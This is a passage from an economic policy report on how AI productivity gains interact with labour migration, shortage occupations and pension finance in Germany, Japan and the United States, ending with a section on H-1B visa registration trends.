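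Few people have used the other new routes. From March 2024 to November 2025, 1,097 people received visas for recognition partnerships and 838 for the experience route, according to the Bundesregierung's *Evaluation des Fachkräfteeinwanderungsgesetzes* (2025). Half of the 1,750 job approvals for recognition partnerships were in medical occupations.

The number of Blue Cards may be a misleading measure of demand from abroad because many recipients already live in Germany and switch from another permit. Blue Card visas for applicants abroad fell 31%, from 11,824 in the first ten months of 2024 to 8,212 in the same months of 2025. The government says that the number of permits depends mainly on vacancies. Weak hiring in IT, perhaps partly because of AI, would fit the decline, but the visa data do not list occupations. The government also cannot say whether the lower salary limit raised the number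 of Blue Cards, and it expects the final results of an official evaluation in autumn 2027.

Indians received 23% of the Blue Cards issued in 2025, more than any other nationality. DW's *Indian workers fill Germany's labor gaps but face hurdles and risks* (2026) reports that some Indian workers fall victim to recruitment scams.

### Falling net migration

Total immigration has fallen even as work permits have risen. Net migration was 663,000 in 2023, according to IW (2026). It fell to 430,000 in 2024 and 235,000 in 2025, according to Destatis' *Bevölkerung Deutschlands sinkt im Jahr 2025 um 0,1 %*. Deaths exceeded births by 352,000 in 2025, so the population shrank by 110,000. Net migration that year was well below the roughly 400,000 a year that the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the Federal Employment Agency's research arm, has estimated Germany needs to keep its labor force stable.

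About 1.48 million people moved to Germany in 2025 and 1.25 million left, and 97,000 more German citizens left than returned, according to Junge Welt's *Nettozuwanderung 2025 zurückgegangen* (2026). Net immigration of foreigners was therefore about 332,000. IW notes that more people are returning to the newer EU member states, which are also aging and need workers themselves. IAB's *Zuwanderungsmonitor* (2026) found that Germany's foreign population had fallen by 0.1% in a year and the number of EU citizens living there by 1.9%.

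Labor migration from outside the EU is growing, but it is still too small to replace other kinds of immigration. BAMF, the federal migration office, counted a record 588,000 non-EU labor migrants in Germany at the end of 2024, only about 1% of the working-age population. Germany also depends on people who came for other reasons, such as refugees and family members. In 2025, 70% of immigrants aged 15 to 64 had jobs, compared with 81% of people without an immigration history, according to Destatis' *70 % der Eingewanderten sind erwerbstätig* (2026). The rate for immigrants was 57% in 2005.

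### What the present government has changed

The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to simplify skilled immigration through a new Work-and-Stay Agency. The process currently involves an embassy that issues the visa, one of more than 1,000 bodies that recognize qualifications, the Federal Employment Agency, and one of more than 500 local immigration offices. The cabinet adopted an outline for the new agency in November 2025.

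In late October 2026 the government decided to leave residence permits with the local offices. According to *Work and Stay* (Knauth, 2026), the ministries could agree only on a shared online platform. The employers' federation objected (*BDA pocht auf Zentralisierung bei Work-and-Stay-Agentur*, 2026). A platform won't make hundreds of offices apply the law in the same way, but it may still help, since digital filing has already made visa applications more complete and cut waiting lists at busy missions by 20 to 30%.

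The government also plans to halve the quota under the Western Balkans rule from 50,000 to 25,000 workers a year from January 2027. The rule, introduced in 2016, lets citizens of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia take any job, even without a recognized qualification. The Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) opposes the cut in *Hohe Arbeitsmarktintegration bei Westbalkan-Regelung* (2026). Employers used the whole quota in 2025, and the agency expected them to do so again before the end of 2026. Unlike the South Korean quota cut, this one would therefore restrict hiring.

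About 546,000 people from the Western Balkans have jobs covered by social insurance in Germany, and 53% of them do skilled work. About 45% of these skilled workers are in shortage occupations, mainly in construction, transport, restaurants and care. Builders say they would lose almost 9,000 workers, according to *Westbalkanregelung* (2026). Like American builders, they have few machines that could do the work instead.

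### Why unemployment and shortages rise together

Knauth reports that German employers cannot fill many of their vacancies, which weakens the case for cutting labor migration even though many people are out of work. In June 2026 the country had 2.94 million unemployed people, or 6.2% of the labor force, 22,000 more than a year earlier, according to the Federal Employment Agency's *The labour market in June 2026* (2026). The car industry and its suppliers are losing about 4,000 jobs a month.

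Unemployment and labour shortages can coexist because unemployed people and vacancies are often in different occupations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region has 100 unemployed machine operators and 20 vacancies for them, and 10 unemployed nurses and 40 nursing vacancies. Even if employers fill every vacancy they can from this group, 80 operators stay unemployed and 30 nursing posts stay empty. If a car plant then dismisses 50 more operators, unemployment rises to 130 and the nursing shortage is unchanged. Hiring 20 nurses from abroad would cut that shortage to 10 without taking a job from any operator.

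Some of the operators could retrain as nurses, but this takes about three years in Germany, and a 55-year-old car worker may prefer early retirement. Distance and pay are also obstacles. An experienced factory worker may be unwilling to take a restaurant job at a much lower wage, and the restaurant may be unable to offer more.

Retirement makes the mismatch worse. Employment fell by an average of 18,000 a month between January and October 2026, or about 180,000 in all, while unemployment barely changed. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions, but the gap suggests that much of the fall came from older workers leaving the labor force without enough young workers to replace them. According to the Federal Employment Agency's *Employment growth is driven by foreign workers* (2026), the number of German and EU employees is already falling.

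### Which shortages AI could ease

The Federal Employment Agency identifies shortage occupations by scoring them on indicators such as how long vacancies stay open, how many unemployed people there are per vacancy, and how fast pay is rising. This is closer to the economic definition of a shortage than a survey asking employers whether they are short of staff. People who immigrated, or whose parents both did, make up 27% of all employees in Germany but a larger share in many shortage occupations, according to Destatis' *Beschäftigte mit Einwanderungsgeschichte 2025 in vielen Mangelberufen überdurchschnittlich stark vertreten*.

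The IAB's own measure of exposure to technology is the estimated share of an occupation's core tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do (Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus 2024, *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt*). Occupations above 70% count as highly exposed. In 2022, 38% of employees worked in such occupations, up from 34% in 2019, and exposure rose most in jobs that usually require a degree. It was highest in manufacturing occupations and lowest in social and cultural ones. The measure covers what is technically possible, not what employers actually automate. Because it reflects the technology of 2022, it must understate what AI can now do in offices.

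Most of the shortages are in jobs less exposed to automation. A 2024 forecast by IW put unfilled posts in 2027 at about 37,000 in sales, more than 27,000 in childcare, more than 22,000 in social work and more than 20,000 in nursing. Of these, only sales looks easy to automate, through online shopping and self-checkout. The others consist mostly of work that software can't do. The same is true of construction and restaurant jobs, and of driving until driverless trucks are common.

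German health care also depends heavily on migrants in jobs that AI has not replaced. The number of doctors without German citizenship doubled in ten years to about 68,000 at the end of 2024, more than 15% of all doctors. AI may well take over part of a doctor's diagnostic work, which would let each doctor treat more patients. But this would not reduce the need for foreign doctors if patients responded by using more care, as an aging population probably will.

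### Does AI reduce the need for immigration?

One argument for lower immigration is that AI reduces the need for foreign workers. If each worker produces more with AI, a smaller workforce can produce the same output, and workers whom AI displaces can fill vacancies elsewhere. *Germany Eyes €300B AI Boost as Worker Shortage Grows* (Jungco, 2026) describes Germany as already using AI to ease its shortage. With nearly 3 million people unemployed, supporters of lower immigration can reasonably ask why the country should recruit abroad before retraining people already there.

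German labor economists mostly reply that the number of workers is the wrong thing to compare. Martin Müller of KfW Research, the research department of the state development bank, told Knauth that the shrinking supply of skilled workers is already slowing the economy. Enzo Weber of the IAB warned of deindustrialization, since industry is losing staff at an unusual rate and speeding up the loss through early retirement. On this view, experienced people are leaving the workforce when they could be learning to use new technology or moving to growing firms.

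Weber and his colleagues also projected in 2025 that AI would barely change the total number of jobs in Germany over 15 years, although about 1.6 million would disappear or be created. If that is right, AI would change which workers employers need much more than how many. With the supply of workers still falling, Germany would need both retraining and immigration.

The projection may be too cautious, because AI has improved very quickly since the economists made it. But a faster loss of office jobs would not by itself supply more carers and builders. The economists' reply is therefore most convincing for manual and care work, while the argument for lower immigration is strongest for office work, where the fall in Blue Card visas from abroad may be an early sign of weaker demand.

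Current policy does not follow this division. The government plans to halve a route that brings in builders, drivers and carers, whose work AI can do least, but has announced no similar limit on the Blue Card, which mostly admits graduates for jobs of the kind AI affects most. There may be other reasons, such as the higher taxes that graduates pay or voters' concerns about low-paid migration. As a response to AI, though, the policy is close to the opposite of what the exposure data would support.

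## Projections: can AI make up for missing workers?

Total output is the number of workers multiplied by the average output of each. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year for ten years, about 90.4% of the workers remain, and each must produce 10.6% more to keep total output constant. That takes productivity growth of about 1% a year.

Living standards depend on output per person, which is easier to maintain if the population shrinks along with the workforce. If the population falls by 0.5% a year while the workforce falls by 1%, productivity growth of about 0.5% a year is enough to keep output per person steady. When the population is growing, total output can rise faster than output per person. Spain's economy grew by 2.9% in 2025 with the help of immigration, but output per person grew far more slowly, according to the Migration Policy Institute.

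Official population projections imply that the working-age population will shrink by an average of about 1.0% a year in Japan, 1.6% in South Korea and 0.5% in Germany until around 2070. If the share of working-age people with jobs stayed the same, output per worker would have to rise by about 11%, 17% and 5% respectively over ten years to keep total output constant. Japan's total population is also projected to fall, from 126 million to 87 million by around 2070, so output per worker would have to grow by only about 0.3% a year to keep output per person constant.

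Ordinary productivity growth could make up for much of the shortfall in workers without AI. In *The U.S.-Born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Bivens (2025) calculates that U.S. productivity has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1969. Projections for AI are therefore most useful when they estimate how much it adds to the growth that forecasters already expect.

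### American forecasts of AI and lower immigration

In its ten-year budget outlook, CBO (2026) expects generative AI to speed up productivity growth while an aging population holds back the labor supply. The forecast gain from AI is small, at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to the think tank AEI. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*, reports that this makes output about 1% higher by 2036 than it would be without AI.

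CBO also expects 2.4 million fewer working-age people in 2035 than it did a year earlier. Bivens put the 2035 population aged 20 to 64 at 206.5 million, so the revision cuts potential workers by a little over 1%, roughly canceling the gain from AI. Lower immigration must explain most of the cut. Bove attributes it partly to falling birth rates, but a child born in 2026 will be only nine in 2035.

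Aging also reduces the supply of workers. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the share of adults who work or look for work will fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, which means about 1% fewer workers from the same adult population. Federal Reserve (2026) estimates put potential labor force growth at about 0.04% in 2026, compared with 1.13% in 2024.

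Bivens calculated that halving the net immigration CBO expected in early 2025 would lower economic growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year over the decade, and that reducing it to zero would lower growth by about 0.4 points. If AI raises growth as much as CBO projects, it would make up half of the first loss and a quarter of the second. Zero net immigration is realistic, since more people probably left the country than arrived in 2025. The calculation assumes that losing 1% of workers reduces output by 1%, which probably overstates the loss, because many recent immigrants have low-paid jobs.

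The Trump administration expects economic growth of 3.0% a year, while CBO expects 1.8%. Bivens calculated that meeting a slightly lower official forecast from 2025 with zero net immigration would require productivity growth of 2.9% a year. The highest rate over any full business cycle since 1969 was 2.4%, between 2000 and 2007.

The largest estimate of missing workers comes from the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that Bove cites, which calculated that lower legal and illegal immigration could leave the country with up to 15.7 million fewer workers by 2035. That is about 9% of today's labor force. To make up for them, the remaining workers would have to produce about 10% more, which is ten times the gain that CBO expects from AI.

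CBO may well be too cautious about AI. It finalized its economic forecast on 3 December 2025 (CBO, 2026), and AI has improved a great deal since then. According to Columbia Gorge News, former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf would now assume a bigger boost than 0.1 points, although he doesn't think anybody can know the right number.

### The German scenario

A German estimate of AI's effect on growth is eight times as large as CBO's. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report from IAB and two partner institutes, Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) compared an economy that adopts AI widely with a baseline that extends past trends. In their projections, AI would raise growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year over 15 years. The extra output would total €4.5 trillion, roughly one year of Germany's current output.

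In the baseline projection, about 4.0 million jobs disappear between 2023 and 2040 and 3.1 million new ones appear. Employment falls by 0.9 million, or about 2%, mainly because of aging. AI would raise output by nearly 13% after 15 years, so on these figures it could easily make up for the output of the missing workers.

AI would not make up for the missing workers themselves because, as the section on Germany noted, it barely changes the total number of jobs in this projection. Much of the extra output comes from using materials more efficiently and from new lines of business, which need staff. German firms could therefore produce 13% more and still have as much trouble hiring.

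The scenario also makes the favorable assumptions that Germany builds enough data centers, that firms invest in equipment and training before they see any return, and that other countries gain about as much from AI, which makes German imports cheaper. Zika and colleagues present the result as an order of magnitude, not a forecast. In November 2026 the economist Oliver Falck said that Germany's high-tech sector was too small, its public administration not digital enough and its schools too slow to adapt, according to the ifo Institut's *Deutschland schlecht auf KI-Boom vorbereitet* (2026).

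Another difficulty is that most of the baby boomers will have retired before most of the gain from AI arrives. Germany will lose about 4.5 billion working hours between 2019 and 2030, according to *Flexibel arbeiten, Arbeitskräfte aktivieren* (Kestermann, Goecke and colleagues, 2026). Germans worked about 62 billion hours in 2019, so output per hour in 2030 would have to be nearly 8% higher to make up for the loss. Even if AI raised productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, it would add only about 4% in five years.

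A newer estimate is close to IAB's, although its reported total is far smaller. Eastmoney's *研究：未来十年人工智能每年可为德国经济增长贡献0.2至0.7个百分点* (2026) reports that AI could add 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points a year to German growth over ten years, for a cumulative gain of up to €323 billion. *Germany’s AI rollout is being sold as a fix* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, cites about €300 billion from Bloomberg, probably from the same source. But at 0.7 points a year, German output would be about 7%, or €320 billion, higher in the tenth year, and the gains over all ten years would total nearly €1.8 trillion. The reported figure therefore seems to be the extra output in the final year, so comparing it with IAB's €4.5 trillion would be a mistake.

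KfW (2026) found that recent studies of various countries estimate the gain from AI at between 0.05 and 2.8 points a year. The table converts these estimates to the ten-year scale used above.

| Estimate | Country | Gain from AI, points a year | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest study cited by KfW | Various | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| CBO, as reported by AEI | United States | 0.1 | 1% |
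| Eastmoney | Germany | 0.2 to 0.7 | 2% to 7% |
| Zika and colleagues | Germany | 0.8 | 8% |
| Highest study cited by KfW | Various | 2.8 | 32% |

Projections range from AI offsetting a twentieth of the loss from a workforce shrinking as fast as Japan's to offsetting three times that loss. The range is so wide that a government can find a study to justify almost any immigration policy.

### How many migrants a country needs

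How AI affects estimates of migrant needs depends on what the country is trying to maintain. IAB estimates that about 400,000 net arrivals a year would keep Germany's labor force stable. This figure is based on the number of workers, so productivity growth would not change it. Higher productivity would only make a stable labor force a less important goal.

Japan's best-known estimate, published in 2022 by the Japan International Cooperation Agency, the government's aid agency, is that the country would need 6.74 million foreign workers in 2040 to reach the government's growth target of 1.24% a year. Japan had 2.57 million in 2025. The estimate predates ChatGPT and is very sensitive to productivity. An extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year, the gain CBO expects in the United States, would make each worker in Japan about 1.5% more productive after 15 years. With more than 60 million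 people in work, that would do the work of roughly a million workers. About 0.4 extra points a year would remove the need for any increase in foreign workers, provided that the extra output came from the sectors that are short of staff.

### Why totals mislead

That condition is unlikely to hold, since AI is best at office work and most shortages are in physical and care work. Imagine an economy that needs 100 workers, 40 in offices and 60 in hands-on jobs such as nursing, building and cooking. After ten years of retirements, it has 36 office workers and 54 hands-on workers. AI has made each office worker 25% more productive, so the offices need only 32 people.

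The economy now needs 92 workers and has 90. This shortage of two understates the problem, because there are four too many office workers and six too few hands-on workers. The six vacancies may be in a care home, and the four surplus workers may be clerks in their fifties.

Japan's economy ministry projects this kind of mismatch for 2040, with a surplus of clerical workers and shortages of both manual workers and people who can work with AI and robots. The Migration Policy Institute puts Japan's expected shortage of health and care workers in that year at nearly 1 million, although the country has spent more than $300 million on developing care robots since the 2010s. (The figure of 570,000 in the section on care homes covers care workers only.)

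The shifts in the German scenario are similar but smaller. After 15 years of AI, IT and information services employ about 110,000 more people than in the baseline, and business services employ about 120,000 fewer. Highly qualified specialists lose the most jobs, while assistants and workers with vocational training lose fewer. Zika and colleagues think AI could free scarce staff for other fields, but they warn against overestimating how much technology will relieve shortages of skilled workers, because most occupations include tasks that machines can support but not take over.

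Stanciuc gives the example of a German homebuilder that used AI to cut the time to process an invoice from four working days to two, but still needs as many bricklayers. If the office staff also took on some of the site managers' paperwork, the site managers would gain time, which is perhaps the most that office software can do for a building firm.

Schneider, Brink and colleagues (2026), in *Chancen künstlicher Intelligenz für die Deckung des Fachkräftebedarfs im Mittelstand*, found that small and medium-sized German firms use AI mainly to take over individual tasks and relieve their staff, without cutting jobs. This can make vacancies less of a problem. Schneider and colleagues expect firms to use AI more as a complement to workers in future, which could create new shortages of people with the right skills.

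Arguments for migrants can also overlook which jobs are vacant. The Migration Policy Institute reports that three quarters of vacancies in the Netherlands could be filled if migrants there participated in the labor market at the same rate as natives. That is a useful reason to spend money on language courses and childcare, but the estimate only compares the total number of additional workers with the total number of vacancies.

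### Who pays for the pensions

Even if total output holds up, someone has to transfer part of it to retired people. Many countries do this mainly by taking contributions from current workers' pay and using them at once to pay current pensions. If every working-age person contributes, the rate needed to balance the system is:

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (retired people ÷ working-age people)

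The Migration Policy Institute cites an OECD projection that the old-age dependency ratio across member countries will rise from 35 in 2026 to 50 in 2060. If the average pension is half the average wage, pension contributions would have to rise from 17.5% to 25% of pay.

Higher productivity lowers the contribution rate only if pensions grow more slowly than wages. Suppose wages rise by 43% by 2060, or about 1% a year, while pensions keep only their present purchasing power. The average pension falls to 35% of the average wage, and the contribution rate stays at 17.5%. If pensions rise as fast as wages, the rate reaches 25% however productive workers become. The United States is in between. New Social Security pensions rise with lifetime earnings, so higher wages from AI would also increase pension spending, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) points out.

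AI might also raise profits instead of wages. For example, if a firm has ten employees who each earn €40,000 and the contribution rate is 20%, the pension system receives €80,000 a year. If the firm replaces four of them with software that costs €60,000 a year, it saves €160,000 in wages and its profit rises by €100,000, but the pension system loses €32,000. To replace that money, the government would have to tax the extra profit at 32%. If the four people find similar jobs elsewhere, their contributions resume without a new tax, so pension funding also depends on whether displaced workers can move into vacant jobs.

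The Wirtschaftsrat, a German business association, accepts that social insurance faces a problem as the value firms create depends less on the hours people work. The Migration Policy Institute argues that fewer workers can support more pensioners only if governments tax the gains from AI and spend the revenue on pensions and care.

The US Social Security retirement fund will run out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI. In 2026, Social Security and the health program Medicare cost 2.7% of GDP more than they receive in payroll taxes and premiums, and the gap will average 5.2% of GDP between 2047 and 2056. CBO expects federal revenue to be 17.8% of GDP in 2036. At that rate, the 1% of extra output that CBO expects from AI would raise revenue by less than 0.2% of GDP, or about a fifteenth of the 2026 gap.

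A much bigger gain would help, but less than one might expect. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modeled a productivity boom of a size seen once in a generation. An ordinary boom of that kind would cut the yearly federal deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% over ten years. A boom caused by AI could lose more than half of that improvement, for five reasons:

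- people live longer and draw benefits for more years;
- displaced workers need income support;
- income shifts from wages to profits and other capital income, which the government taxes less;
- interest rates rise, so the debt costs more;
- an AI arms race raises military spending.

Reason estimates that displaced workers alone would cost between 15% and 40% of the new tax revenue from AI. At the middle figure of 25%, the cost would be $250 billion a year by 2036. A universal benefit of $3,000 per person a year would use up all the new revenue.

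In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner studied scenarios that combine faster productivity growth with job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income going to capital. They favor policies that would work reasonably well in several of these scenarios. Elmendorf told reporters that AI can improve the budget if the government does nothing about the disruption, but he neither expects nor recommends such inaction.

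### Migrants contribute now and retire later

Working migrants start paying taxes as soon as they arrive. CBO estimated that the rise in immigration between 2021 and 2026 would lower federal deficits by $0.9 trillion from 2024 to 2034, although it cost state and local governments more than they gained. CBO expects the 2025 immigration restrictions to add $0.5 trillion to deficits by 2035.

Ten-year budget estimates, however, overstate the fiscal benefits of immigration, because few new arrivals retire within ten years. Suppose a country admits 100,000 people aged 25 every year, and each works for 40 years and then draws a pension for 20. For the first 40 years, these migrants pay into the pension system and draw nothing from it. By then there are 4 million extra workers, and the number stops growing. Over the next 20 years, the number of retired migrants rises to 2 million. The group then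 has 50 pensioners per 100 workers, the ratio the OECD already expects for its members in 2060.

Steady immigration therefore gives a country several decades in which AI or a higher retirement age could close the gap. The example leaves out migrants' children, who would improve the ratio if they worked and paid contributions. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the US population aged 25 to 54 would have shrunk by more than 8 million between 2000 and 2023 without immigrants and their US-born children.

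Guest-worker schemes avoid the cost of supporting migrants in old age by sending them home before they retire. The Migration Policy Institute objects that this moves the cost to poorer countries, many of which are now aging quickly too. Workers who have paid into several countries' systems for a few years each can also end up without a pension from any of them. The institute suggests letting migrants control their retirement savings and take the money with them when they leave.

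## When AI displaces professionals abroad: evidence on migration

Estimates of how many migrants a country needs usually assume that enough people will want to come. AI could change how many do if it displaces the programmers, call-center agents and bookkeepers in India, the Philippines and elsewhere who serve companies in rich countries. More of them might then emigrate, but they may find fewer jobs because AI can do the same work in rich countries.

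### Why displaced professionals might leave or stay

Low wages protect office workers from software less than they protect factory workers from robots. Suppose a call-center agent in Manila costs $8 an hour and handles eight calls an hour, or $1 a call, while an AI system costs 30 cents a call (these numbers are invented). The agent would have to cost $2.40 an hour to match the software.

Whether someone who loses such a job emigrates depends on pay in both countries, the chance of getting in and the cost of trying. Over the first year:

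expected gain = chance of success × (pay abroad − pay at home) − cost of trying

Suppose a programmer earns $12,000 a year at home and could earn $60,000 abroad. The chance of getting both a job and a visa is 30%, and exams, recruiters and applications cost $10,000 whatever the result. The expected gain from trying is 0.3 × $48,000 − $10,000, or $4,400. If AI pushes pay at home down to $6,000, the expected gain rises to $6,200, and leaving looks more attractive. But if AI also removes half the openings abroad, the chance of success falls to 15%, and the programmer can expect to lose $1,900 by trying.

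The programmer must also be able to raise the $10,000. Saving a quarter of a $12,000 salary takes a little over three years. Someone who earns $6,000 and can save only a tenth of it would need almost 17 years. A fall in income can therefore make people more eager to leave but less able to afford it. *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens, 2025) argues that migration policy toward poorer countries still rests on the outdated assumption that economic development reduces emigration. If development does not reliably reduce emigration, a loss of income will not reliably increase it.

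Many displaced workers would find other work at home. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, modeled an economy like those of Latin America, where about half of workers have informal jobs, without legal protection or social insurance. In the model, cheaper AI pushes formal workers into informal work if it substitutes for them, but increases formal employment if it complements them. Nobody in the model can emigrate, so it does not show how many would leave instead. Montes-Rojas and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that only 2 to 5% of jobs in the region are at serious risk of automation by generative AI. That is probably too low now, because AI agents can now carry out long tasks by themselves.

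### What robots did to migration

Nobody has yet observed AI displacing professionals on a large scale, so the longest record of how automation affects migration comes from research on robots. Chopra and Mukherji (2025), in *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2015. They counted anyone with no education beyond high school as low-skilled. To exclude the effects of local booms and slumps, they used robot adoption by the same industries in five European countries as an instrument.

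Each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the growth of an area's low-skilled immigrant population by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 1.04 points for low-skilled natives. Immigrants were less likely to move to areas with many robots and more likely to leave them. Among people with more education, immigrants and natives responded similarly.

These immigrants mostly moved within the United States, and the losses were concentrated among people who had lived there for more than a decade. The effect on arrivals from abroad was too small to distinguish from chance. Moving within the country requires no new visa, so the American result probably overstates how readily displaced people would cross a border.

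Immigrants' departures helped the natives who stayed. Natives' wages fell by 0.07 percentage points less in an area with a typical share of low-skilled immigrants than in one at the 25th percentile. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an additional robot per 1,000 workers lowers American wages by 0.42%, so if the two estimates are comparable, the benefit is about a sixth of the loss. On average, immigrants' mobility protected natives' pay but not their jobs. This fits the Norwegian finding that displaced factory workers lost more when migrants were competing for the jobs they would have moved into.

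*The Impact of Technological Change on Immigration and Immigrants* (Giesing, 2023), which covers 403 German counties, is the only one of these comparisons to include both robots and AI. Giesing found that robots had no significant effect on how many immigrants arrived, but lowered migrants' wages at every skill level. Demand for AI skills increased immigration and widened the gaps in pay and unemployment between migrants and natives.

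The AI result measures employers' demand for people who can build or use AI, not AI replacing workers. In *Technological Change and Immigration*, an earlier version of the research, Giesing and Rude (2022) searched online job advertisements for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and used demand for the same skills in Switzerland as an instrument. Only about 0.6% of German advertisements mentioned any AI skill in 2020. Low-skilled immigration rose in these places too, although few low-skilled people can have come for AI jobs. Perhaps cities with growing technology firms also need more cleaners and cooks.

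Giesing and Rude compared yearly levels of immigration rather than changes, so some of the effect may come from cities that attracted migrants anyway. Their data on AI and migrants end in 2019, before generative AI reached most offices. Giesing found that the harm to migrants came entirely from the sectors least exposed to AI, possibly because people leaving exposed sectors crowd into the others. That crowding could make it harder for displaced professionals to start again in a less exposed occupation.

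Automation in a rich country can also destroy jobs in a poorer one that installs no machines. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, estimated that American robots cost Mexico about 270,000 jobs between 1990 and 2015. Mexican factories assemble many goods for American firms, and robots make it cheaper to do this work in the United States. Faber measured each Mexican area's exposure from the export industries it had in 1990 and the number of robots those industries later installed in the United States. In an area with average exposure, the share of people in work grew 0.43 percentage points less than it would have with no exposure. Job losses were larger for men than for women, and largest for machine operators with little education. Exports and the number of export factories also fell, which supports the explanation that work moved to the United States.

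The World Bank study *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* reached a different conclusion about jobs. It found that one more American robot per 1,000 workers lowered growth in Mexican exports per worker by 6.7% but left total wage employment unchanged. The studies cover different periods (the World Bank data start in 2004) and measure exposure differently. Both find that Mexico lost exports, but they differ on whether displaced workers found other jobs there.

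Neither result measures how many Mexicans emigrated because of American robots, but they suggest that what happens to a displaced worker depends heavily on the local economy. AI could displace workers abroad faster than robots did, because a bank can replace a foreign call center by ending a contract, without building a factory at home.

### Lost office jobs in Asia

Some of the most direct evidence that AI is displacing professionals in Asia comes from Malaysia. *New AI technologies and employment outcomes in Malaysia* (2026), a report from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, notes that few studies cover developing countries. In its policy paper on the subject, ISIS Malaysia estimates that job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI are about 69% higher than average. The rate is about one and a half times the average in jobs where AI mainly replaces tasks, and below average where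 it mainly assists people.

The link is getting stronger over time and is strongest for women, people early or midway through their careers, and those with higher education. Many graduates in the first half of their careers could qualify for a skilled-worker visa elsewhere. But counting lost jobs does not show whether the people who lost them found other work in Malaysia or left.

AI also threatens freelancers who sell their work online to customers in richer countries. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several studies of online labor markets, which generally find that AI has reduced demand or earnings in writing and translation. Freelancers who lose foreign customers may find it particularly hard to migrate because they have no employer abroad to sponsor a visa.

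The large Indian outsourcing firms matter more for migration, since they employ programmers in India and also send some to work at clients' offices in the United States. Their use of American visas has fallen sharply. Infosys registered only 759 people for the 2026 H-1B visa lottery, and Tata Consultancy Services registered 284, according to EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026). But lottery entries are a bad measure of total employment. A firm that can no longer afford to send a programmer to Texas may have the same person do the work from Hyderabad, in which case employment in India rises as visas fall, whereas AI would reduce both.

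Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026) reports that Indian firms are instead extending existing visas, hiring people who already hold one and recruiting Americans. This suggests that their American clients still need workers and that visa costs explain much of the fall. To learn whether AI is also eliminating jobs in India and the Philippines, one would need to track staff numbers and graduate recruitment at the firms' Indian offices and at Philippine call centers.

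### H-1B demand before and after the $100,000 fee

Employers enter candidates for H-1B visas in a lottery each March, and those selected can apply for one of 85,000 places. Indians have accounted for an estimated 71% of approved applications in recent years, according to The Pioneer's *H-1B visa registrations drop 38.5% in FY 2027*. The table gives registrations by lottery year. The figures up to 2025 come from WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*, and the 2026 figure from SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

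| Lottery | Eligible registrations | Of these, for people entered only once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 301,447 | 211,304 |
| 2022 | 474,421 | 309,241 |
| 2023 | 758,994 | 350,103 |
| 2024 | 470,342 | 423,028 |
| 2025 | 343,981 | 336,153 |
| 2026 | 211,600 | not given |

The fall in 2024 came mainly from a drop in repeat entries, where several employers had entered the same person, and had little to do with demand for workers. Repeat entries fell from 408,891 to 47,314. Many of these people then appeared as single entries, which is partly why the last column rose that year.

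The 2025 decline came before the Trump administration's $100,000 fee. The number of people entered only once fell by about a fifth. About 57,600 employers took part in the lottery, up from 52,700 a year earlier, according to the law firm EIG Law, but they entered fewer people on average. The accounting firm EY suggests that a rise in the registration fee from $10 to $215 may have contributed. An extra $205 matters little to an employer determined to hire a particular programmer, but it adds up for a firm that enters thousands of people in the hope that some will win. AI and weak hiring in technology are other possible causes, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

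In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on employers that bring in new H-1B workers from abroad. Registrations the following March were 38.5% lower than a year before. The White House says registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92% (Kulkarni, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*). The 2026 lottery also gave higher-paid workers better odds for the first time (US Citizenship and Immigration Services, *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4*). Both changes fall hardest on firms that bring in relatively low-paid programmers from India.

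SHRM reports that 71.5% of the people selected hold advanced degrees from American universities, up from 57% a year earlier, and that 17.7% are in the lowest wage category. A firm that wants to avoid the entry fee has good reason to hire a foreign graduate who is already in the country.

Even so, USCIS had received enough applications to fill all 85,000 places by July 2026 and held no second lottery, according to Mintz's *USCIS Announces FY2027 H-1B Cap Reached* (2026). There were still about 2.5 registrations for every place. AI could therefore eliminate much of the demand for foreign programmers without reducing the number of H-1B visas, which would fall only once demand dropped below the cap.

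The rules are also still changing. A federal judge struck down the $100,000 fee on 8 June 2026 (Weaver, 2026, *Judge strikes down $100K H1-B visa fee*). Trump renewed it in September despite the ruling (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*), and the extension runs through September 2027 (Legal 500, 2026, *Business Immigration Monthly*). In August the government had proposed a separate charge of $103,265 on every application that counts toward the cap (Department of Homeland Security, 2026, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*), so employers could no longer avoid a fee by hiring foreign graduates of American universities. If this charge takes effect, registrations in March 2027 could fall sharply even if AI has no effect on demand.

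### Separating AI from visa rules and the business cycle

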